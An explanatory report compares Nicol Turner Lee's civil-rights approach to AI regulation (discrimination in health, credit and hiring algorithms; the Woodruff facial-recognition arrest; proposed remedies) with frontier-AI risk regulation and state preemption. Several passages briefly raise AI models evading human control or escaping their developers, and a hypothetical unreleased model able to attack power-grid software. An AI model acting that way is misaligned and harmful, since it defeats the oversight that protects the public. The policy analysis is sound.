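# Nicol Turner Lee on civil rights harms and frontier AI risk in regulation

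## Who Turner Lee is and the policy debate she entered

Nicol Turner Lee is a sociologist who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. She argues that rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should protect people from the discrimination, surveillance and exclusion that AI systems already cause. Since 2023, many researchers, company leaders and officials have made a different case for regulation, that the most capable AI models could do very large harm if people misuse them or lose control of them. Both camps ask governments to act on "high-risk" AI, but they often mean different systems, so a law that satisfies one may do little for the other.

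### Career and the AI Equity Lab

Turner Lee came to AI from the study of internet access. She has a doctorate in sociology from Northwestern University and was the first person to run the Media and Technology Institute at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies. There she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission later cited in its National Broadband Plan, according to her Brookings staff biography, *Nicol Turner Lee*. She then led research and policy at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council. Brookings made her director of its technology center in June 2020, as the Benton Institute reported in *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director* (2020). Her book *Digitally Invisible* (2024) is about unequal access to the internet in the United States. As of November 2026, she also co-hosted the center's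 podcast, TechTank, where she discussed funding for inclusive AI in Brookings' *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026).

In 2023 she launched the AI Equity Lab at Brookings, and she presented it that December at a Brookings discussion among Black women who work on AI. The Lab mainly brings people together. It runs workshops, publishes research and set out to build a "Hidden Figures Repository", a directory of under-represented experts for journalists and policymakers. Turner Lee described its program in Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024), which names Renée Cummings, a criminologist and data scientist at the University of Virginia, as her co-director. The Lab would gather experts in six "high-risk areas": criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing and voting rights. These are parts of life in which a person or a system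 makes decisions about people, rather than kinds of AI model. Brookings also lists financial services and workers' rights among the Lab's subjects, and extends its work to Africa, India, Southeast Asia, the Caribbean and Latin America. The center has involved more than 60 experts, by its own count in Brookings' *Why an equity lens is critical*.

Turner Lee has also worked with people outside the civil rights field. Brookings lists her as a member of an AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security convened and of the board of the Partnership on AI, an international organization for ethical and safe AI.

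### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

She had formed her approach before the arguments of 2023 began. In June 2020 she told a Brookings webinar that "the potential for discrimination increases with each generation of technology," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists Emphasize Importance of Addressing Biases in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2020). In 2022 she co-hosted a podcast episode on civil rights and AI with Cummings and Lisa Rice, the head of the National Fair Housing Alliance, which Brookings later re-released as *From The TechTank Archives*. The fullest early record is Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a public discussion she moderated on December 5, 2022.

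The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published the Blueprint two months earlier. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist then at that office, took the audience through its five protections:

- Automated systems should be safe, and they should work.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and their designers should test for disparities between groups.
- People should have built-in protection from abusive data practices, and a say in how others use data about them.
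- People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put a problem right.

Friedler also explained that the drafters defined the scope by impact rather than by technology, because technical choices change too quickly to base a definition on. The protections apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services such as health care.

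As moderator, Turner Lee mostly asked questions, but she also called the document long overdue and "a glide path on what equity looks like." She raised a claim from her own research that the US civil rights system was not designed to deal with digital risks. She said that people often cannot see how an algorithm has treated them, and that it is unclear whether existing law is agile enough to let them take the matter to court. Jerome Greco, a supervising attorney at the Legal Aid Society in New York, answered with an example from criminal defense. Police run a photograph through facial recognition software and put the resulting match into a photo lineup, and a witness picks it out. Greco can challenge the lineup but cannot challenge the software, because prosecutors never offer its output as evidence at trial.

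The Blueprint could not fix that because it was not binding. Greco and Harlan Yu, the executive director of the advocacy group Upturn, also objected to a disclaimer that appeared to exempt law enforcement and national security, where Yu thought people needed the protections most. Alex Engler, a Brookings colleague, said that leaving the work to the agencies that oversee housing, health or credit leads to better rules because those agencies know their fields, but that "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing."

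OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before this event, but no one on the panel mentioned it. An audience member did mention computer scientists who talk about GPT-3 and GPT-4, and called that "a very different conversation." Turner Lee's priorities were therefore not a reply to the extinction warnings of the following spring.

### Two meanings of "high risk"

In this report, a *civil rights harm* is a loss of equal treatment or access for people whom the law protects from discrimination, in areas such as credit, housing, work, health care or policing. Lawyers distinguish two ways this can happen. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking rule or system burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

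Friedler's example at the Brookings event was a hiring tool that learns the characteristics of a company's existing employees and so reproduces its past discrimination. If the company has hired mostly men for twenty years, the tool gives higher scores to applicants who resemble those men and lower scores to women, even though nobody programmed it to consider sex and the application form may not include it. This is disparate impact if the needs of the job do not justify the scoring. It would be disparate treatment if a manager had ordered the programmers to mark women down. The tool also relies on a *proxy variable*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It measures how closely applicants resemble current employees as a substitute for how well they would do the job.

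Turner Lee considers such a tool a *high-risk system* because it helps to make a consequential decision about a person. Turner Lee (2023) uses the term this way in *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, a written statement to the US Senate, where her examples include credit, mortgages, college admissions and employment. This classification doesn't depend on a system's general capability, so it would apply to the hiring tool even though the tool might be a modest statistical model that runs on a laptop.

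People who worry about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use "risk" differently. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) are concerned with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety, such as helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, or evading human control. Their definition of a frontier model is narrower than the one above because it covers only models that could have such dangerous capabilities. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm from AI, through misuse or loss of human control. *Existential risk* is the extreme case, which includes human extinction.

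Each meaning leads to its own kind of law. *Use-based regulation* applies rules according to what a system is used for, while *model-based regulation* applies them according to how capable a model is or how much computing power went into training it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the European Union's AI Act set a similar threshold at 10^25. The hiring tool falls so far below both thresholds that no adjustment would bring it in, but a rule about hiring would cover it as soon as an employer started using it.

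For a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a model-based rule applies before anyone uses the model. It can require the developer to test whether the model would help an attacker break into a power grid. A rule about hiring applies only once an employer uses the model to rank job applicants, and then both kinds of rule apply. A list of sensitive uses such as hiring, housing and credit does not cover an attacker's use of the model against the grid.

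Legislators can take both approaches, as the EU did in one law. Its list of sensitive uses already included hiring, access to education, public benefits and financial services when Engler described it in 2022, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate category for models that pose "systemic risk." A computing threshold is also less exact than it looks. Anderljung and Korinek concede that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and that capability is only a proxy for risk, so a regulator who relies on the threshold has a milder version of the employer's problem.

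A *private right of action* lets a harmed person sue without waiting for a government agency to act. *Preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, which can void stronger protections that a state has already passed.

### How 2023 divided the field

The *ethics-versus-safety debate*, over whether AI policy should put present harms or catastrophic risks first, became prominent in 2023. In March an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey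 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The organizers wrote in the release, but not in the statement, that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

In early November 2023, the United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Within two weeks, Michelle Donelan, the British minister in charge, came to Washington to discuss the summit at an event recorded in Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023). Donelan said that the organizers had "focused exclusively on the frontier" because other international efforts had not. The agenda still included bias and disinformation, as societal harms, alongside misuse and loss of control. Turner Lee was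 not on the program, but Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at her center, interviewed Donelan and asked whether concern about existential risk was overshadowing algorithmic discrimination.

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues were running the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door meetings between September and December at which more than 150 experts advised senators. Each meeting had its own topic, so senators heard about the two kinds of risk at separate meetings. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists people from Turner Lee's circle at several of them. Dominique Harrison, then a co-chair of the forthcoming AI Equity Lab, attended the November 1 session on "high impact" AI, which dealt with discrimination law, facial recognition, hiring and housing. Turner Lee attended the seventh forum, on November 29, and submitted her written statement for it.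 Cummings attended the eighth, on December 6, which was about "doomsday scenarios." Schumer opened that forum by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)," their probabilities that very advanced AI would end badly or well.

Turner Lee's statement does not mention frontier models or extinction. She was keeping to the forum's assigned topics, which were transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thinks about catastrophic risk. The statement is good evidence of what she wants Congress to do about consequential decisions.

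After the meetings, the four senators continued to treat the two subjects separately. In May 2024, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they published a policy roadmap with one chapter on "High Impact Uses of AI" and another on "Safeguarding Against AI Risks." The chapter on uses covers discrimination and the enforcement of existing civil rights law, and in it the senators were open to case-by-case requirements on "high-risk uses." In the chapter on risks, they noted that experts had proposed everything from computing thresholds to classification by use, and they asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do.

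## The harms she points to: discrimination, surveillance and exclusion

Turner Lee describes AI discrimination as a chain that starts with a system's design and ends with a person who has nowhere to complain. Her fullest account is her Senate statement of November 2023, which Brookings published with footnotes, so readers can check many of her examples against the original research. The research mostly supports her, but her wording is sometimes looser than the findings, and the details affect who should fix a problem and how.

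### From a biased design to no redress

In her account, bias can enter through the developer's norms and values, the quality of the training data, and the setting in which someone uses the system. For example, a developer might treat past promotions as a measure of talent, the training data might contain few dark-skinned faces, or police might run blurry camera stills through software that its developer tested on clear portraits.

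An organization then uses the system to help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care, often without telling the people concerned. Those who do find out can't see how the system treated them, an obstacle she had raised at the Blueprint discussion. In the statement she calls this the "black box" problem, which includes how the organization applied the system as well as its inner workings. Discrimination claims usually depend on a comparison with others in a similar position, so people who can't make one may never suspect they have a claim. Those who do "often lack a clear path toward social or financial redress," and she wants Congress to give them a private right of action.

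Her line "People discriminate, not computers" belongs to this last step. She had just written that it was unrealistic to expect consumers to take their grievances to "abstract AI models." The line is about who has to answer for the harm. She names developers, deployers and licensees, who can't excuse themselves by saying the algorithm made the decision. The line doesn't settle how to divide the blame when one company built a system, another bought it and an employee acted on the result. Turner Lee counts unintended disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination, and in her best-documented example nobody has shown any intent to discriminate. So the line doesn't mean that every biased system has a prejudiced person behind it, though it is easy to misread that way.

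### Health spending as a proxy for illness

That example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

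The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and mistrust or bias in the exam room.

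The algorithm predicted spending well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

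Turner Lee told senators that the system "consistently excluded Black patients" because it relied on what people had paid toward hospitalization. That is inaccurate in two ways. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm selected, though it selected far fewer of them than their illness warranted. And the algorithm was predicting total medical spending on each patient, not using the patient's own payments as an input, so deleting one input would have left it predicting the wrong thing. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, they cut the bias by 84%.

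Doctors had not fixed the problem. Of the patients in the program, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the program had chosen those whom a health-based algorithm predicted to be sickest.

The case fits Turner Lee's view of responsibility, because people chose to predict cost and could choose differently. The choice was standard across the industry, and it was defensible because the programs exist partly to save money. Telling patients that the hospital used an algorithm would not have exposed the bias, because the researchers needed the inputs, the scores and the later medical records of thousands of people to find it.

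### Thin credit files

The statement reports that credit-scoring models are 5 to 10% less accurate for lower-income and minority borrowers. Turner Lee took the figures from *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), an article by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers and about 10% less accurate for people in the bottom fifth of incomes.

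The article draws on *How Costly is Noise?*, a study by the economists Blattner and Nelson (2021). They linked credit records for 50 million anonymized consumers to data on property, income and ethnicity. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether those applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. They measured accuracy roughly by how often a score ranked someone who later defaulted as riskier than someone who didn't. In this direct comparison, scores were 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants. The 5% and 10% figures come from a separate model of mortgage lending.

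Turner Lee presents the gap as coming to light with the use of AI in credit models. Blattner and Nelson found it in VantageScore 3.0, a credit score already in wide use, and then asked whether better models would remove it. They distinguished "modeling bias," in which a model misses patterns specific to a group, from "data bias," in which the records contain less information about that group. If modeling bias were the cause, training a separate model for each group should have narrowed the gap. They trained such models, including machine-learning models with hundreds of variables, but the gap barely changed.

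The main cause was thin credit files. Someone with one credit card and no previous mortgage gives a lender little information, and a single late payment years ago can lower their score disproportionately. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no history of default, where the economists pointed to differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable default is. Noisy scores also lead lenders to approve some loans that borrowers can't repay. But people whom lenders turn down lose the chance to build a record, so their files stay thin.

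The study supports Turner Lee's point that poor data can disadvantage a group even when the model is sound. It gives less support to the remedy she draws from it, which is continued evaluation and possible changes to lending practices. An audit would detect the gap, but replacing the lender's algorithm would not close it. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half, which would require more information about people with little credit history. Blattner suggested that banks could lend to some people with low scores and see who repays.

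This is in tension with Turner Lee's call for a national privacy standard that limits how much data companies collect about people, and with her objection to lenders who consider whether an applicant uses a Mac or a PC. The two aims are compatible if the law distinguishes records of repayment from guesses about a person's background, but a blanket limit on data could prevent people with little credit history from building fuller credit files.

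### Hiring software since her statement

For hiring, Turner Lee relied on older reporting, including a 2018 article about an Amazon tool that discriminated against women. Much larger evidence came in May 2026, when *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Curry (2026) reported in *Stanford Study* that the vendor was Pymetrics, which has applicants play online games, and that the applications dated from December 2018 to December 2022.

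The researchers used the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment guidelines that flags a position if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions that failed the test for their group. Equal recommendation rates would have moved 40,000 more of their applications to the next stage, the researchers wrote in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). Failing the test does not by itself prove disparate impact, since the job may justify the screening.

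The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled every position. A tool might recommend many Black applicants for warehouse jobs and few for finance jobs, and the average would look fair. A vendor that published only overall figures could therefore look unbiased even though hundreds of thousands of people applied for jobs in which its tool disadvantaged them.

The study also found a harm that Turner Lee's statement does not describe. Because many employers used the same vendor, the tool rejected some people everywhere they applied more often than chance would predict. This happened to 10% of those who sent four applications. The researchers found no such pattern in a separate set of 83,000 applications to large companies. Turner Lee's list of developers, deployers and licensees is harder to apply to these repeated rejections, because each employer made only one of them and may not have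 known about the others.

The researchers don't yet know why the tool was biased, according to Stanford University (2026). Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that the company actively tried to remove bias and still ended up with it.

Pymetrics scored games, not text, so these figures don't measure bias in language models, which vendors are now using as the basis for new screening tools. In Brookings' *Measuring Black women's trust in AI* (2025), an episode of Turner Lee's podcast, Raj Korpan, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, said research shows that language models infer who a user is from how the person writes, and that the inference changes their answers. His students' early results suggested the same, though he gave no figures and wasn't discussing hiring in particular. If the same happens when a model reads job applications, removing applicants' names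 would not be enough to prevent discrimination.

### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Turner Lee's main example of surveillance is Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the facts in its 2025 ruling on her lawsuit, *Woodruff v. Oliver*.

A carjacking victim told police about a woman who had been with him before the robbery. An officer found her on a gas station's security video and sent still images for a facial recognition search. The image quality was low, and the woman's hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice, but the court record doesn't explain how he chose her. Another detective put an eight-year-old photograph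 of Woodruff into a lineup, and the victim picked her.

When the officer in charge saw Woodruff in custody, she realized at once that police had the wrong person, because the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. A magistrate still set a $100,000 personal bond, which is a promise to pay if the defendant fails to appear. Police released Woodruff that evening, and she went to the hospital with contractions. The court dismissed the charges on March 7.

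Turner Lee called Woodruff the sixth known person "in Detroit" whom police had falsely accused because of facial recognition. That count is wrong for the city. Fortune (2023) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of three such allegations against Detroit police, and *Third person sues Detroit Police over false arrest based on facial recognition* (Cwiek, 2023) reported that Woodruff was the third person to sue. Six may be a national figure.

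Woodruff sued the city and the officer who had requested the arrest warrant. The parties agreed to drop the city from the case in 2024, and Judge Judith Levy ruled for the officer on August 5, 2025. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons." But Woodruff had to show that the officer lacked probable cause, or had lied or been reckless with the truth to get the warrant, and Levy found she had shown neither. The officer did not know about the pregnancy when she wrote the request, and Woodruff's lawyer cited no applicable law that required the officer to investigate further.

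Levy did not decide whether using facial recognition had made the arrest unlawful. The ACLU had argued that a lineup cannot correct a false match, because the software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness is likely to choose one of them. Levy found the ACLU's arguments compelling but could not rule on them because Woodruff's side had declined to adopt them. She added that the officer would probably have had immunity anyway, because police had no warning from earlier cases against relying on the technology in this way. According to Newsday, Woodruff's lawyer said that he would appeal and that the city had offered to settle before the ruling.

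Her case supports Turner Lee's complaint about redress, but two other Black men whom Detroit police wrongly arrested received compensation under existing law. Robert Williams received $300,000 and an agreement that a federal court will enforce for four years, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. Michael Oliver received $110,000, according to Kamani's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (2026).

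It is less clear that biased software caused Woodruff's arrest. The ACLU gave the court studies showing more false matches for women and people of color. But the picture was poor, and the real suspect may not have been in the police database, in which case every candidate the software returned was wrong. The police department blamed the lineup and defended the software, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Turner Lee would hardly welcome this use of "people discriminate, not computers", since it blames a detective rather than the technology.

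Detroit kept the software but changed the rules for using it. Police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup identification; they also need independent, reliable evidence. The rule addresses the third of Turner Lee's entry points for bias, the setting in which the software is used. It would have prevented police from seeking the warrant for Woodruff without more evidence.

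### Missing languages and mistrust

Exclusion, in Turner Lee's work, means that AI serves some people badly or leaves them out. In October 2023 she and Regina Ta published a Brookings article, *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*. In her statement to the Senate, she summarized its argument that developers train generative AI on a limited set of languages, so the models omit more accurate accounts from diverse communities. A model learns a language from examples, so it has less to learn from when there is little text in that language. Speakers of that language then get a worse tool, and everyone else gets answers that leave out what those speakers have written.

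Unlike the other harms in this section, those from training data begin when developers build large general-purpose models, before any bank, hospital or police force uses them. Turner Lee sees more data as only a partial answer. She told senators that even a fully representative dataset would raise the question of whether people had agreed to its use, and she pointed out that developers had trained models on thousands of books without their authors' knowledge. She also feared that AI-generated work would flood creative markets and hurt "diverse voices" most, though her statement includes no measurement of this predicted effect.

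Mistrust can also exclude people if it keeps them from tools that would help them. This was the subject of the August 2025 podcast, in which Turner Lee interviewed Korpan and Zarah Guillemet, a high school student who had worked with him on a survey of Black women. Turner Lee did not conduct the research. *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025), published in October, describes the survey of 58 Black women, recruited through community and personal networks, in February and March 2025.

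Of these women, 94% were impressed by what AI can do and 53% were anxious about its future use. Only 15% supported its use by law enforcement, and 6% believed that organizations use it ethically. Women who reported harm from institutions, especially the police, were more likely to mistrust AI. Age made less difference than the researchers had expected. On the podcast, Guillemet said that women between 30 and 40 were more mistrustful than those between 60 and 70.

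Turner Lee connected this to interviews for her book on internet access, in which people repeatedly told her they didn't trust the internet. She suggested that distrust of an institution carries over to AI because the technology adds to the institution rather than replacing it. A patient who distrusts a clinic has little reason to trust the software its doctors use, and may not know they use it.

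The survey is too small to establish this. Six percent of 58 people is three or four women. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The researchers also didn't survey a comparison group, so the results can't show that Black women trust AI less than other people do. Korpan said that the mistrust among women in their thirties might be common to everyone that age, and that the link between past harm and mistrust was a correlation. Turner Lee called the work preliminary and said she did not want to go further than the researchers had.

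The answers also give little sign that mistrust was keeping these women away from AI, since 73% of them wanted to use it in their jobs.

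## The remedies she proposes and what they would do about frontier models

In the Senate statement that Brookings published, Turner Lee made three formal recommendations and ranked them by urgency. Congress should act at once on consumer disclosures for high-risk systems. It should also explore a formal commission and let people sue when AI has harmed them. She treats a federal privacy standard as the groundwork for disclosure. She also suggests a rating system modeled on Energy Star, the voluntary US label for energy-efficient appliances, an idea she had set out in a 2022 book chapter. She offered these as ideas for senators to develop and left some of the details open.

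| Remedy | Who must act | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer disclosure | Companies that develop, deploy or license a system | Use of a "high-risk" or "high-impact" system | Not specified |
| Formal commission | Congress, by setting it up with members from government, industry, universities and civil society | An act of Congress | Nobody, since it would only make recommendations |
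| Private right of action | The harmed person, who sues a developer, deployer or licensee | Harm in a high-risk area, intended or not | The courts |
| Federal privacy standard | Companies that collect personal data | Collecting or using data that the standard rules out | Not specified |
| Energy Star-style rating | Developers who choose to take part | The developer's own decision | Buyers, who can avoid a poorly rated system |

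Two hypothetical cases help to test these proposals. In the first, a bank's software rejects a mortgage applicant. In the second, a developer has a dangerous AI model that it has not released. Turner Lee does not make this comparison herself.

### A rejected mortgage applicant

Suppose the software turns the applicant down because her credit file is thin. With disclosure, she would learn that an automated system had helped to decide. US law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, but a lender can truthfully cite "limited credit history" without revealing how unreliable the score is for people with short records. Turner Lee wants companies to go further and explain what standard a tool should meet and disclose its flaws, so that consumers can "interrogate the bases for decision-making." Few applicants will do that, but a regulator or a lawyer with fifty such notices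 could, and the applicant would at least learn that there was something to contest.

Notices and the testing behind them cost money. Kinsey Fabrizio, the president of the Consumer Technology Association, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that more than 80% of its members were startups or small and mid-sized businesses, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Her complaint was about conflicting state laws, but small companies would also pay to comply with a federal rule. The cost is limited because the requirements apply only to AI tools that make consequential decisions. Fabrizio said she uses AI to track her children's school pickups, and the company that sells such a tool would not have to disclose anything. A startup that sells mortgage software would have to pay, which is reasonable because its mistakes can make someone lose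 a home.

The applicant can already sue under the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Turner Lee cited both laws when she told the same subcommittee that existing law forbids AI systems to deny people opportunities unlawfully (*Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2025). So a new private right of action would add less in lending than in areas with weaker laws, though it would explicitly cover the software's developer as well as the bank.

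Winning would still be hard. The applicant would need to show that the software had treated her unlawfully and, to recover the cost of losing the loan, that she would otherwise have got it. The bank holds most of the evidence. A court can order the bank to hand over its records, and a disparity across thousands of applicants is easier to prove than one person's loss, so the right would probably work better for groups than for individuals. Public enforcement can also spare individuals from having to prove their losses. No student had to do so in a $2.5 million settlement, cited in Turner Lee's testimony, between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student loan company. The company had allegedly failed to reduce the risk that its automated underwriting would disadvantage Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students, but because the case settled, no court tested the allegation.

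A privacy standard might stop a bank from using irrelevant facts about an applicant, but it could also make discrimination harder to detect. To find out whether software disadvantages Black applicants, a tester has to know which applicants are Black. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in a hospital algorithm because they had patients' race as well as their scores. Turner Lee wants the standard to govern data that reveal protected characteristics but doesn't discuss an exception for testing. Congress could write one that allows a bank to use such data in an audit but not in a lending decision.

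The rating would be more useful to the bank, because the bank chooses the software. Evaluators can rate this kind of tool well, by the reasoning in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025). A model that predicts whether borrowers will default has one task, and evaluators can compare its predictions with what happened. Different evaluators should get the same result from the same data. But a single grade could hide bias, as an overall average did for the hiring tool that Bommasani and colleagues studied, so the label would have to report results by group and by use. Vendors with bad results could also stay out of a voluntary scheme unless large lenders refused to buy unrated software.

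Even with a good rating, the bank would still need to do its own tests. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives employers similar advice in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She expects vendors to reveal few proprietary details, so she tells employers to evaluate hiring tools on their own data and keep monitoring them.

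In the short run, the commission would do the least for the applicant. Congress could ignore its advice, and Turner Lee suggests that either the commission or the existing agencies could work out how the private right of action would operate. If Congress chose the commission, the applicant would have to wait for its report before suing under the new right. Putting disclosure first would avoid some of the delay, but not the wait to sue.

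### An unreleased model with dangerous cyber abilities

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid, but has not released it. There is no consumer to notify and no injured person who could sue. A privacy standard might remove personal data from the training set, but the model's ability to attack computers does not depend on medical histories or credit records.

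Parts of the other remedies would still help. The rating system depends on agreed tests, and the developer or an outside evaluator could run cybersecurity tests before release. But Wang and Barocas argue that a general-purpose model's test scores are a poor guide to how it performs real tasks, because prompting and further training can change its behavior greatly. They recommend regulating uses and impacts instead. Their objection applies only in part to a test for one dangerous ability. If a tester gets the model to break into a replica of the grid's control system, that shows the danger regardless of how the model does on other tasks. A failed attempt proves much less, since someone else might prompt the model better.

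Disclosing flaws would also help if confidential reports went to a government office or the grid's operator, giving them time to repair the software. A public label that described the model's best attacks would help criminals. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified alongside Turner Lee and made the related proposal that the government should monitor frontier capabilities in real time and get early access to them.

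Turner Lee expects liability to make developers look for bias before anyone sues. The threat of lawsuits could also make a frontier developer test and secure its model. But that threat weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Victims of an attack would also face a version of the mortgage applicant's problem, because they would have to prove which model the attackers used and that the attack would have failed without it.

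Testing, disclosure of flaws, liability and a commission could all help with both civil rights harms and frontier risks, though they would need different recipients, triggers or expertise. Consumer notices and lawsuits for compensation require an identifiable person affected by a decision or an attack. None of the five remedies would let anyone delay a model's release. In 2025 Turner Lee asked the House for human oversight and independent audits as well as disclosures, which is closer to what frontier regulation requires. But she tied these measures to "automated and autonomous decisions," and an unreleased model has not yet made any such decisions about the public.

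Some opponents of new AI rules would reject them for both civil rights harms and frontier risks. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, sorted 28 concerns about AI. It put discrimination and AI-enabled cyberattacks in the same category, as problems for AI-specific measures short of regulation, such as research funding or industry standards. Turner Lee's voluntary rating would fit that approach, but her private right of action would not.

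### What a frontier law could take from the states

Turner Lee wants national standards, but she also wants states to keep making their own. At the 2025 hearing she said a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected, "would have threatened states' rights and the public interest." In her written testimony she called the states "laboratories of democracy." The two positions are consistent if federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed.

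Fabrizio still wanted the pause. She said legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and the resulting patchwork was "crippling" for a small business. Turner Lee counted the laws states had enacted and found just over 100 in 38 states. Companies have to comply only with enacted laws, so the number of bills overstates the burden. But many of them sell in every state, and a hundred laws are still a lot for a small company to read.

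Turner Lee was objecting to a blanket moratorium. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would add protections against frontier risks in exchange for limits on state law. Large frontier laboratories would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and publish their risk assessments before releasing a model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The bill would also bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

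The ACLU warned that this could block state antidiscrimination requirements for AI developers, along with privacy and safety rules. Sacha Haworth, executive director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up civil rights laws for nothing.

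The draft preemption bill would have left in place generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies and rules about how people use AI after deployment, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A state could still punish the bank for unlawfully rejecting the mortgage applicant, but it might not be able to make the software's developer test for bias while building the model. In Turner Lee's account, bias often begins with the developer's choices and training data, so states would lose power over the stage at which it is easiest to prevent. The federal duties would not fill this gap because they concern catastrophic risks and large developers, so a small vendor of mortgage software could avoid the state testing requirement without facing a federal one.

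### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. On October 16 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic, the AI developer, had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

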